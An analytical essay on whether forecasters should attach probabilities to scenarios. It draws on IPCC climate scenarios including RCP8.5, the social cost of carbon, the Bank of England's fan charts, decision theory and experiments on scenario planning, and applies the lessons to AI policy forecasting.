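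Writers who leave out probabilities usually say they want to avoid false precision, meaning numbers more exact than the evidence supports. The record in climate science and central banking helps show whether leaving them out achieves this or only leads readers to invent their own.

### Forty scenarios and no odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. Climate modellers needed them because future warming depends on how much people emit. The IPCC had told the scenario writers to assume no new climate policy.

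According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Review of Major Climate-Change Scenario Exercises*, the writers based four storylines on the combinations of two uncertainties: whether people would care mainly about prosperity or balance it with the environment, and whether the world would become more integrated or more regional. In the A1 storyline, every developing country grows as Japan and South Korea did from the 1950s to the 1980s, and world population peaks at 9 billion by 2050.

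Modelling teams then turned the storylines into numbers. The organisers picked one model's version of each storyline as a "marker" and asked the other teams to match its population, GDP and energy use to within 5% or 10%. Of the 40 final scenarios, 26 did so. Counting scenarios to see which emissions were most likely therefore partly measures how many teams matched the markers as asked.

The storylines also turned out to be a poor guide to emissions. Changing only the fuel and technology assumptions within A1 produced about as wide a range of emissions as changing population and economic growth.

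The IPCC gave no scenario a probability and described none as "central" or "best-guess". Climate modellers had asked for a central case, a high case and one in which greenhouse gases stabilised. The IPCC considered labelling its scenarios this way, but instead recommended that modellers use all four marker scenarios. Most later studies used two or three.

### Schneider's objection and the reply

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in 2001 that governments can't judge a risk without some idea of how likely it is. He argued that if the experts who built the scenarios wouldn't supply probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own.

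Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, note that climate scientists who wanted to put probabilities on future temperatures gave the scenarios equal likelihood. Other researchers counted how many scenarios fell within each range of emissions. According to *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026), studies that use climate scenarios still mostly pick a few of interest or treat them all equally.

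Readers who assign their own probabilities to the same range can reach very different conclusions. In 2001 the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, without saying which part of the range was most likely. A reader who thinks every part is equally likely would put the chance of warming above 5°C at 18%. A reader who thinks the middle is most likely, with the likelihood falling in a straight line to zero at each end, would put it at less than 7%.

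Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. They argued that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones. They also pointed out that each scenario combines assumptions about population, growth, technology and much else. Giving a scenario a probability would require estimating how likely every combination of these factors was, and they thought any such estimates would be spurious.

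Swart, Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Agreeing to disagree*, explain the difference between social and natural systems in terms of time. In a natural system the past determines the future, but in a social system people also act to bring about a future they want. Scientists can estimate more and more accurately how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes, because the amount is a fact about the planet. There is no comparable fact yet about how much coal China will burn in 2060, because that depends on decisions Chinese officials have still to make, which the forecast itself could influence.

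Schneider answered that experts on natural systems also have to give probabilities for things nobody can measure. The geopolitical forecasting tournaments also support his view, because good forecasters did well on questions about what governments would do.

The reply by Grubler and Nakicenovic is more convincing if one considers whose choices are being forecast. A government deciding whether to tax carbon shouldn't treat its own decision as a random event, but it can sensibly estimate what other governments will do. The IPCC writes for all governments, so nearly every choice in its scenarios is made by one of its readers. A single ministry planning for AI, by contrast, mostly needs to forecast the choices of foreign companies and states.

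Some of the dispute was about what to assign probabilities to. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program suggested that it may not help to ask for the probability of "an A1 world", which is a detailed story rather than one class in a partition. But most users wanted the scenarios for their emissions figures, and could reasonably ask how likely emissions were to exceed a given level.

IPCC authors never agreed on a single approach. In the 2001 assessment, the natural scientists rated findings on a numerical scale of likelihood, while most of the economists and other social scientists who wrote about cutting emissions ignored the guidance on uncertainty. One chapter, *Scenarios*, stated that nobody can rigorously assign probabilities to the assumptions behind long-range social futures.

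### Probabilities inside each storyline

Van Vuuren and colleagues tried to satisfy both sides. They accepted that nobody could say how likely each storyline was, but thought experts could say something useful about what would happen within one. For example, future economic growth is hard to predict partly because nobody knows whether the world will become more integrated. If a storyline assumes that it will, the plausible range of growth rates is narrower.

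They chose ranges for the main uncertain factors to fit each storyline and ran an energy model 750 times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Without climate policy, total emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Both differences between the storylines and uncertainty within them contributed to that range.

IPCC (2007) gave probability distributions for warming under several emissions scenarios. These are conditional forecasts. They assign probabilities to the atmosphere's response to emissions, which scientists understand fairly well, but not to the emissions path people will choose.

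Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, warned that officials would believe whichever expert probabilities suited their existing values and would treat any published distribution as a true description of the future. They preferred robust decision making, which leaves probabilities until last. Both fears were reasonable, but officials and researchers can misread a scenario in the same ways when it has no probability, as they did with the RCP8.5 scenario.

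### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the highest of four emissions pathways that climate modellers adopted in the early 2010s. It is named for the extra energy the Earth would be absorbing by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) explains that the pathway was meant to lie at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century if emissions followed it.

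Some researchers began to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", which readers took to mean the likely result of doing nothing more about climate change. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped develop the pathways, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome". Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* partly blames poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

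The mistake was easier to make in 2011 than it looks now. Global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while clean energy was still expensive in most countries. According to Skeptical Science, many experts then expected about 4°C of warming under existing policies.

Criticism grew after 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi pointed out that RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100 and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, because more realistic baselines lead to better policy. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know about the worst case, but if it treats that case as the expected one, it will overestimate the average damage and may spend too much.

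RCP8.5 also had defenders. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) found that the pathway matched total historical emissions to within 1%, and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Warming depends mainly on total CO2 emissions, but a change in annual emissions has little effect on the total at first. If annual emissions match a scenario for twelve years and then fall 10% below it for three, the fifteen-year total is only 2% lower.

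Other defenders argued that studying a very high-emissions scenario reveals dangers that don't appear at lower temperatures. Warming could also release more carbon from soils and oceans than models assume, in which case lower emissions would have the same effect as those in RCP8.5. These are good reasons to study RCP8.5, but they don't show that it is likely.

The climate scientist Michael Mann worried about how people would use the criticism. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), he noted that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. President Trump later exploited the dispute, declaring in May 2026 that the UN's top climate committee had admitted RCP8.5 was wrong. RCP8.5 is a scenario rather than a prediction, and the committee, the IPCC, had neither created it nor admitted it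 was wrong.

The IPCC did eventually comment on likelihood. Its 2021 report described the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5 as "low" given recent changes in the energy sector, as quoted in *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024). Researchers had been presenting such scenarios as business as usual for about a decade when the IPCC's 2022 report, according to Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, said they should not do so.

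This history mostly supports Schneider. The writers gave no probabilities, and many readers assumed a high one. However, users also overlooked a number they did have, the 90th percentile. That number wasn't a probability, because modellers don't choose which scenarios to publish by sampling possible futures at random. To prevent the misreading, the writers would probably have needed to put a likelihood next to the scenario's name in every chart, as weather forecasters do with rain.

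### What emissions did

Actual emissions stayed close to RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Their growth then slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone* reports that emissions have generally followed a middle scenario for several decades.

So the scenario sets have had good coverage, meaning that what happened fell inside the range they offered. This is a weak test, because the ranges were wide and the scenarios in a set all start from the same place and take decades to separate. A set published in 2011 has had only fifteen years. The lower edge of the next set has already failed in one respect, because its most ambitious scenarios had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which didn't happen.

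Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario from each generation through the same simple climate model.

| Highest scenario | Published | Median warming by 2100 | 5%–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

Climate policy and cheap solar power explain only part of the fall in the last row. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than today's policies do. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of this gap, and that the rest, more than half, comes from using an extreme scenario that was never very likely as the baseline.

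Chris Smith, who helped write the new scenarios, gives more credit to progress. He told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that it became implausible because people cut the growth of emissions. If the scenario's writers had stated in 2011 how likely they thought such high emissions were, it would be much easier to tell how far expectations have moved.

### The scenarios for the next IPCC reports

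*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven new scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next round of IPCC reports. Median warming by 2100 ranges across them from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set.

The developers again assigned no probabilities. They judge all seven scenarios plausible and accept that the future might fall outside the range. They no longer include a scenario without climate policy, the kind of baseline that people had mistaken for a forecast. Their "medium" scenario instead keeps policies as they were in 2025, and they warn readers not to treat it as the most likely.

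Readers may still treat one scenario as the most likely. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change* describes how users given a high, a middle and a low scenario tend to ignore the outer two and treat the middle one as a confident forecast. Many developers therefore offer an even number of scenarios, so that none is in the middle. The new set has seven, including one called "medium", which readers could treat as a forecast in the same way.

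The developers also expressed a view about likelihood when they dropped SSP5-8.5 as implausible, but they would not say whether the high scenario is nearly as implausible or quite likely. Hausfather gives detailed odds within each scenario. For example, he puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2150 at about one in four if policies stay as they were in 2025, but nobody involved gives a probability that they will.

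### A price that needs an average

Calculating the *social cost of carbon* from climate projections requires probabilities. The social cost of carbon is the harm, in money, that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over the centuries it affects the climate. US regulators used it to decide whether a rule that cut emissions was worth its cost. An extra tonne does more damage in a hot, crowded future than in a mild one, so a single figure has to be an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is.

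Suppose an extra tonne of emissions does $50 of harm in a low-emissions future, $150 in a middle one and $500 in a high one. The average harm is $233 with equal weights and $155 with weights of 30%, 60% and 10%. A rule that costs $200 for each tonne it prevents would therefore pass a cost-benefit test with the first set of weights but fail with the second.

In 2010, when US agencies first agreed on a common figure for the social cost of carbon, they took five scenarios from an existing comparison of models and weighted them equally. Nobody had shown that the five were equally likely, so the weights were the kind of improvised probabilities Schneider had predicted. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended replacing this approach with proper probability distributions.

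Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, led the work on these projections, which run to 2300. Kevin Rennert and colleagues published them in 2021.

1. For population, they extended the United Nations' statistical methods, which project births and deaths country by country.
2. For economic growth, they combined a statistical model of many countries' histories with a survey of experts.
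3. For emissions, they asked experts for a range of outcomes at different rates of economic growth, taking into account the climate policies that the experts expected. They also tested the experts on questions with known answers.
4. They drew thousands of possible futures at random from these distributions, keeping the links between growth and emissions.

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon by running each future through a model of climate and damage, with and without an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and averaging the difference in damage across the futures. In 2022 Rennert and colleagues put the cost at $185 a tonne, with a 90% range of $44 to $413. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the same projections in 2023 and arrived at $190.

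The experts in the third step were forecasting climate policy, which Grubler and Nakicenovic thought nobody could assign probabilities to. The experts' forecasts may be poor, and nobody will be able to score the later ones for centuries. But the equal weights of 2010 were also a forecast, made with less thought, so in this case leaving out probabilities had hidden false precision rather than avoided it.

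Even with better probabilities, the final figure is imprecise. The agency's estimate was $120 a tonne if it discounted future harm at 2.5% a year and $340 at 1.5%, so the choice of discount rate, which is partly ethical, mattered at least as much as many of the forecasts. Some climate decisions don't need an average. Smith and Stern (2011) argue that a lack of usable probabilities rules out calculating expected benefits, but not managing risk. For example, a government can decide to stay well away from dangerous levels of warming without pricing each tonne of emissions.

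### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England can check its forecasts more easily than climate economists can, because it forecasts inflation every quarter and statisticians outside the Bank measure the result within a few years. In February 1996 it began publishing the forecast as a *fan chart*, in which shaded bands spread out from the present. The Bank expected inflation to fall inside the whole fan 90% of the time and inside the darkest central band 30% of the time.

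After 1997, the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, was responsible for the forecast. Its members used three judgements to draw the fan for each future quarter.

1. They chose the single most likely rate of inflation.
2. They chose how wide the fan should be, starting from the size of past forecast errors and adjusting it if the outlook seemed more or less uncertain than usual.
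3. They chose the skew, which is how much larger the risk was on one side than on the other.

A formula then turned these judgements into probabilities. It joins halves of two bell curves at the most likely rate, with a spread of *s*₁ below it and *s*₂ above it. The chance that inflation exceeds the most likely rate is *s*₂/(*s*₁ + *s*₂), and the mean forecast exceeds that rate by about 0.8 × (*s*₂ − *s*₁).

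If the committee thinks 2% inflation is most likely and both spreads are 1 percentage point, the chance of inflation above 4% is about 2%. If the members worry about energy prices and raise the upper spread to 1.5 points, that chance rises to 11%, the chance of inflation above 2% rises from 50% to 60%, and the mean forecast rises to 2.4%. The method is both attractive and suspect because it turns a few conversations about risk into a full set of probabilities.

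### The fans in 2021 and 2022

The economist Kenneth Wallis compared the early fan charts with later inflation and found that the one-year-ahead forecasts overstated the uncertainty. Inflation was unusually stable at the time.

In May 2021 the Bank's central forecast for inflation a year later was a little above 2%. Inflation in the second quarter of 2022 was about 9%, far outside the fan. If the upper spread was about 1.5 points, an error of 7 points had a chance of around two in a million under the forecast. The Bank had based its fans largely on experience of smaller shocks. It then faced disrupted supply chains after the pandemic, followed by a sharp rise in energy prices caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

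The Bank soon erred in the other direction, forecasting in August 2022 that inflation would exceed 13% by the end of the year. The government capped household energy bills that autumn, and inflation peaked at 11.1%. The forecast had assumed no such policy, so comparing it with the outcome isn't a fair test of the Bank's economics.

The number of misses alone is also an unfair test of the fans. A 90% fan published every quarter for 25 years should miss about ten times, and one bad spell of two and a half years would account for all ten. The fans of 2021 are discredited because inflation went so far beyond them. Their misses also came together, when people most needed to know the risk, so a fan that is right 90% of the time on average can still be useless in a crisis.

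### Bernanke's review

The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate in recent years, but that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar errors. So the errors did not come from publishing a fan chart instead of a single line.

He nevertheless recommended that the Bank drop the fans, which he thought had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't explain more directly, and received little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish selected scenarios alongside its central forecast. A scenario can show what would happen if energy prices jumped or workers demanded larger pay rises, and how the Bank might respond to each, whereas a fan shows both dangers only as a slightly wider band at the top.

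This argument is strong on explanation but weaker on foresight. The Bank would have helped people in 2021 by publishing a scenario with 9% inflation, but someone would first have had to think it worth including. Forecasters may find it easier to ask "what if gas prices triple?" than to triple the width of a fan chart for no stated reason, but they still have to think of doing either.

The Bank accepted the recommendations and changed its publications in stages. In August 2024 its governor, Andrew Bailey, described three cases for how persistent inflation might be. In the first, inflation fades as the energy shock passes. In the second, bringing inflation down requires a period of weak demand. In the third, the way firms set prices and wages has changed permanently. The Bank's May 2025 report included two scenarios with figures, one with weaker demand and the other with more persistent inflation.

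Committee members have said which cases they give more weight to, but not how much more, so investors have to guess where interest rates are going. Central banking once supplied numerical probabilities, but now has the same gap that Schneider complained about in climate science.

### Why the two fields moved in opposite directions

What each field needed the numbers for explains their choices better than the quality of their evidence does. The Bank stopped publishing probabilities even though it had about a hundred quarterly results to learn from. Climate economists began assigning them to outcomes as far away as 2300, with no results from that far ahead to learn from.

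The social cost of carbon is a weighted average, so somebody has to choose the weights. The fan charts didn't feed into any comparable formula. The nine committee members vote on interest rates after weighing the risks for themselves, and a single fan chart could hide their disagreements. They meet eight times a year, so they can soon correct a mistake. A power station built under a carbon rule will run for decades, so regulators have more to gain from getting the odds roughly right at the start.

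The moves were also partial. Climate modellers still refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios, though economists who price carbon no longer wait for them to do so. Central banks used scenarios without probabilities even while the Bank was publishing fan charts. In a stress test, a central bank checks whether commercial banks would survive a severe recession. The recession's exact likelihood matters little, because the purpose is to find out which banks are too weak.

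AI policymakers could divide the work in the same way. Someone setting the size of an insurance fund for AI accidents needs probabilities, because the premium is based on average losses over good and bad years. Someone checking whether hospitals could keep working during an AI-enabled cyberattack can start with a scenario.

### What carries over to AI

The Bank's experience depended on repeated outcomes. Some AI outcomes also repeat, since developers release new models every few months and testers measure them. Forecasters could publish a fan chart for METR's time horizon a year ahead, and would soon know how often it was right. But AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can use past errors to set the width of a fan chart for its arrival date.

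Making forecasts repeatedly didn't prevent the Bank's errors when conditions changed, and it may not prevent errors in AI forecasting. Someone who extrapolated METR's trend in early 2024 would have produced a forecast for two years later that was far too low, and the errors on earlier models would have given little warning. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how likely it is that the past is a bad guide and widening the fan to match, but that estimate has to come from judgement.

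Climate science and central banking also had measures that nearly everyone accepted. People argued about why inflation reached 11.1%, but few disputed the figure, and the Bank could not change it because it forecasts inflation but does not measure it. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to count but have an agreed unit. The time horizon comes close to such a measure for AI, though METR considers it unreliable for very long tasks. By contrast with inflation data, much of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies whose progress it describes.

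Climate forecasters have another advantage over AI forecasters, because they can use physics to estimate how much warming would follow from an assumed emissions path. The 90% range for the "medium" scenario, from 2.2 to 3.9°C, is wide, but it is based on physical laws and more than a century of temperature records. Economists have no comparable laws for estimating how rapid AI progress would affect jobs. Conditional forecasts are therefore a riskier compromise for AI than they were for climate.

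Forecasts that change behaviour cause trouble in all three fields. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered this largely intractable as a problem of prediction. The Bank faces this problem constantly. If it forecasts that inflation will be too high in two years, it will probably raise interest rates to prevent that, so a useful warning often later looks like a bad forecast. Similarly, a government that believed a forecast of dangerous AI by 2029 might delay such AI by restricting chips, and critics could then say the forecasters were wrong.

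The practical remedy is to state which policies a forecast assumes. The Bank based its main fan chart on the path of interest rates that investors expected, and the climate scenario called "medium" assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025. AI forecasters do this less consistently. The AI Futures Project's expectation of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development, but many survey questions about AGI don't specify what regulation to assume. If an answer to one of those questions proves wrong, nobody will know whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or government policy.

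## Which approach leads to better decisions

A forecast that is too vague to score can still be precise enough to act on. Suppose preparing for a rapid regime of AI progress costs £10 million and prevents a loss of £100 million if that regime arrives. The break-even probability is 10%, because a 10% chance of losing £100 million costs £10 million on average.

If ministers agree only that the chance is between 20% and 60%, they should prepare. Waiting would cost £20 million on average at the bottom of that range and £60 million at the top, so they don't need a more precise number.

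A range of 5% to 30% is narrower but less helpful, because it includes the break-even point. Suppose ministers think 5% and 30% are equally likely to be the right figure. The average is 17.5%, so they would prepare, at a cost of £10 million. If researchers could first establish which figure was right, ministers would wait at 5%, losing £5 million on average, and prepare at 30%, spending £10 million. The average cost would fall to £7.5 million, so the research would be worth up to £2.5 million. The same research on the 20% to 60% range would be worth nothing, since ministers would prepare whatever the result.

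Ministers who don't trust any of these numbers could choose the action with the smallest maximum regret.

| Action | Cost if the rapid regime arrives | Cost if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| Wait | £100 million | 0 | £90 million |

Under this rule, called *minimax regret*, ministers would prepare whatever the probability. If the true chance is 5%, they pay £10 million to avoid an average loss of £5 million. A government that treated twenty such risks this way would spend £200 million to avert, on average, one loss of £100 million.

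With two actions and two futures, using the rule also amounts to choosing as if each future had a 50% chance, which is a strange assumption about a risk that most experts put at 5%. Ministers may still want to overpay for safety if the loss would be irreversible, but they can do so openly by counting the loss as larger. If they treat it as equivalent to £400 million, the break-even probability falls to 2.5%.

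Classifying futures without assigning them probabilities is enough when every credible probability leads to the same choice. RAND's advice to plan for AGI as defence planners do for a war, without first agreeing on the odds, works well in such cases. It works less well for deciding how much to spend. If quadrupling the budget only doubles the loss averted, the best budget is proportional to the square of the probability. It is then nine times larger at 60% than at 20%, so planners who would prepare at any probability in that range still need a narrower estimate to set the budget.

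### Accurate forecasts and good choices

Friedman and colleagues found that rounding made good forecasters' scores much worse, but rounding harms a decision only if it moves a forecast across the break-even point. With three categories, rounding turns a forecast of 98% into 83%, and a minister whose break-even point is 10% prepares either way. It also turns a forecast of 8% into 17%, which leads the minister to prepare instead of waiting.

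The forecaster with the better score can give worse advice. Suppose the true chance is 12%, and one forecaster says 8% while another says 40%. The first forecaster's error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, and the second's adds 0.078. But a minister who trusts the first will wait, at an average cost of £12 million, while one who trusts the second will spend £10 million on preparing. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses classic examples from fisheries management to show that choosing the models with the best forecast scores can lead to worse results for the fishery.

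Scores are still a good guide to which forecaster to consult when making many different choices. Suppose the possible loss is always £100 million, but the cost of preparing is spread evenly between nothing and £100 million across choices. Someone who acts on a forecaster's probabilities will have an average regret of £50 million times the forecaster's Brier score, or £5 million for a score of 0.10. A government with a single choice and a break-even point of 10% specifically needs a forecaster who can tell 8% from 12%.

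### Which futures to separate

In 1963 the economist Jacob Marschak proposed a rule for deciding how finely to divide the future. Two futures belong in the same class if every available action has the same payoff in both. Classes formed by this rule make up a *payoff-relevant partition*.

The example above needs only two classes, one in which an unprepared government loses £100 million and one in which it loses nothing. It doesn't matter whether the rapid regime begins in America or China. The date doesn't matter either, unless the government can postpone its preparations, in which case it needs to distinguish early arrival from late arrival.

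The right classes depend on what the decision-maker can do. A labour ministry has to separate the UK scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy because their unemployment levels differ widely. An official responsible only for AI security could reasonably treat them as one, since the Government Office for Science gives them similar security scores of 5 and 4.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when finer information is worth having. His result implies that splitting a class of futures into smaller ones never hurts an ideal decision-maker, and helps only if it would change an action. For example, if ministers will learn which class they are in before they choose whether to spend £10 million on preparing, splitting a class would help them only if it could change that choice.

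| Class | Chance | Loss if unprepared | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, quick adoption | 10% | £100 million | Prepare |
| Fast progress, slow adoption | 20% | £4 million | Wait |
| Slow progress | 70% | 0 | Wait |

If ministers learn only that progress is fast, the average loss from being unprepared is £36 million, so they prepare. Their average cost across all futures is 0.3 × £10 million, or £3 million. If they also learn how quickly firms adopt AI, they prepare only when adoption is quick, and the average cost falls to 0.1 × £10 million + 0.2 × £4 million, or £1.8 million. But if the loss with slow adoption were £25 million instead of £4 million, they would prepare in both cases. The extra information would then save nothing, though it could not make them worse off, because they could always ignore it.

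Blackwell also proved a converse, that if neither of two partitions is a subdivision of the other, each is better for some decisions. Dividing futures by the pace of AI progress and dividing them by who controls AI are two such partitions, so no single classification will suit every department best.

An ideal decision-maker gets the extra information without effort and keeps all their probabilities consistent while using it. Psychologists have tested how well ordinary people do this.

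### Managing a fishery

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a fishery policy that would balance economic and environmental goals under great uncertainty. Each participant used one of two computer tools. One presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and the other as forecasts with probabilities.

In a talk covered by Maven's Notebook in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023), Andrew Parker described an experiment in which he and other researchers randomly assigned people to use either scenarios or forecasts. Participants chose among 79 policies, 18 of which had a relatively high expected value. Five of those 18 were also robust, meaning they performed well over a wide range of futures. Both groups explored the policies in similar ways and were equally likely to find one with a high expected value.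 But people with scenarios chose the robust policies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. People with forecasts were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it, even though only they had been given probabilities for the other futures.

This is the most direct comparison of the two methods, and scenarios did better. However, the problem suited them because all five robust policies also had a high expected value, so people gave up little by attending to the worst cases. Parker said that participants found they could guard against unlikely but frightening futures for little extra. In the £10 million example, the same attention to the worst case could lead people to prepare when the chance was only 5%. The experiment does not show whether scenario users would notice that robustness had become too expensive.

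Columbia University's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, originally predicted that scenarios would help people find an adaptive policy missing from their initial list of options. In the published experiment, the two groups made different choices but did not differ in how they explored. There is therefore better evidence that scenarios help people choose cautiously than that they help people think of new options, although advocates often emphasise the second benefit.

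### Experts judging highways and ports

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested scenarios on people with relevant experience. They ran workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency in the United States, where company executives, government planners and other experts assessed investments for the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of professions in each. In all three workshops, experts gave recommendations before reading their scenario and again after hearing how the other groups had judged the same investments. In the first two, they also gave recommendations after discussing their own scenario.

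Working with a single scenario shifted people's advice in a predictable direction. At the port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgments after working with one scenario. Where their group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 39 of 62 changed judgments became more favourable, and where it had found the investment wasteful, 48 of 70 became less favourable. The experts were assigned scenarios at random, so their advice depended partly on chance. A health department that tests its plans against only the more advanced AI scenarios should expect a similar shift in its judgments.

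Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only about 36% of their judgments, compared with more than 70% for everyone else. Part of this gap exists because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. But it also suggests that one workshop may have little effect on a minister who is certain either way about whether AI is overhyped.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors.

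| Strategy | Share of recommendations before the workshop | Share after seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Set aside funds for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The shift towards flexibility is encouraging for people who use scenarios to prepare for AI, since an expandable scheme is often the best way to deal with an uncertain future. But the study is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it had no control group. The agencies wanted everyone's input, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical test also treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although each expert made 13. And nobody knows whether the flexible strategies were better. Flexibility usually involves trade-offs, and half of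 the recommendations were still for the least flexible option, perhaps because the experts thought American infrastructure needed money urgently.

A business simulation provides some evidence that scenarios can help when a change of strategy is needed. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who analysed multiple scenarios were better at switching, though the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before.

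### Feeling better informed

People may think scenarios have helped them when they haven't. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast demand for six phones and tablets and decide how many of each to make. Every student saw 20 weeks of past sales, and two thirds of them also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language.

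The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average, compared with 24 for those given mildly worded scenarios and 23 for those given strongly worded ones. The students with scenarios also made worse production plans, with expected sales of 628 and 643 units instead of 665. Yet they rated the scenarios more than 4 out of 5 for usefulness.

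The scenarios seem to have strengthened people's tendency to read too much into the latest figure in a series. If sales had just risen, students apparently took the optimistic scenario seriously and discounted the pessimistic one, and if sales had fallen, they did the reverse. For a product with little noise in its sales, each unit by which the latest figure exceeded the average raised the error by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 with them.

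Forecasting the long-range future of AI is very different from forecasting next week's phone sales. The phone-sales scenarios contained no useful information, and the students could have done well by averaging the past figures, which nobody can do for AGI. But people could easily make the same mistake with AI scenarios. An official with one scenario in which AI progress stalls and another in which it accelerates might treat each disappointing new model as confirmation of the first and each impressive one as confirmation of the second.

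Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, reported a more favourable result from 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or a loss. For example, a retraining scheme sounds better when people are told that 80% of displaced workers find jobs than when they are told that 20% don't. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and the students in Goodwin and colleagues' study would have given a misleading answer to the same question. The framing result is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on people's opinion of their own work.

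### Do scenarios make people more or less confident?

Advocates often say that scenarios cure overconfidence. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker found some support for this. He asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share in a business problem they chose, and they widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. But he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because he asked them to think again.

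In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Apparently, reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek found an increase in how confident people said they were. Someone can feel surer of their best guess after reading two scenarios and still accept that the outcome could be far from it. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, the number and type of scenarios also affected the ranges people gave. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall effect on confidence. At the port, experts' average confidence in their recommendations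 was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, although they had changed most of their individual judgments.

Wider ranges would usually improve forecasts. *Unpacking the Future*, from the business school INSEAD, reports that people's 90% ranges for quantities such as stock prices typically capture only 50–60% of outcomes. It describes a simple way to widen them by asking people about nearer dates on the way to the distant one. Adding an opposing scenario may not have the same effect. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people gave more extreme forecasts for one scenario, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen an opposite scenario, although a good scenario should lead to the same forecast whatever else is in the set.

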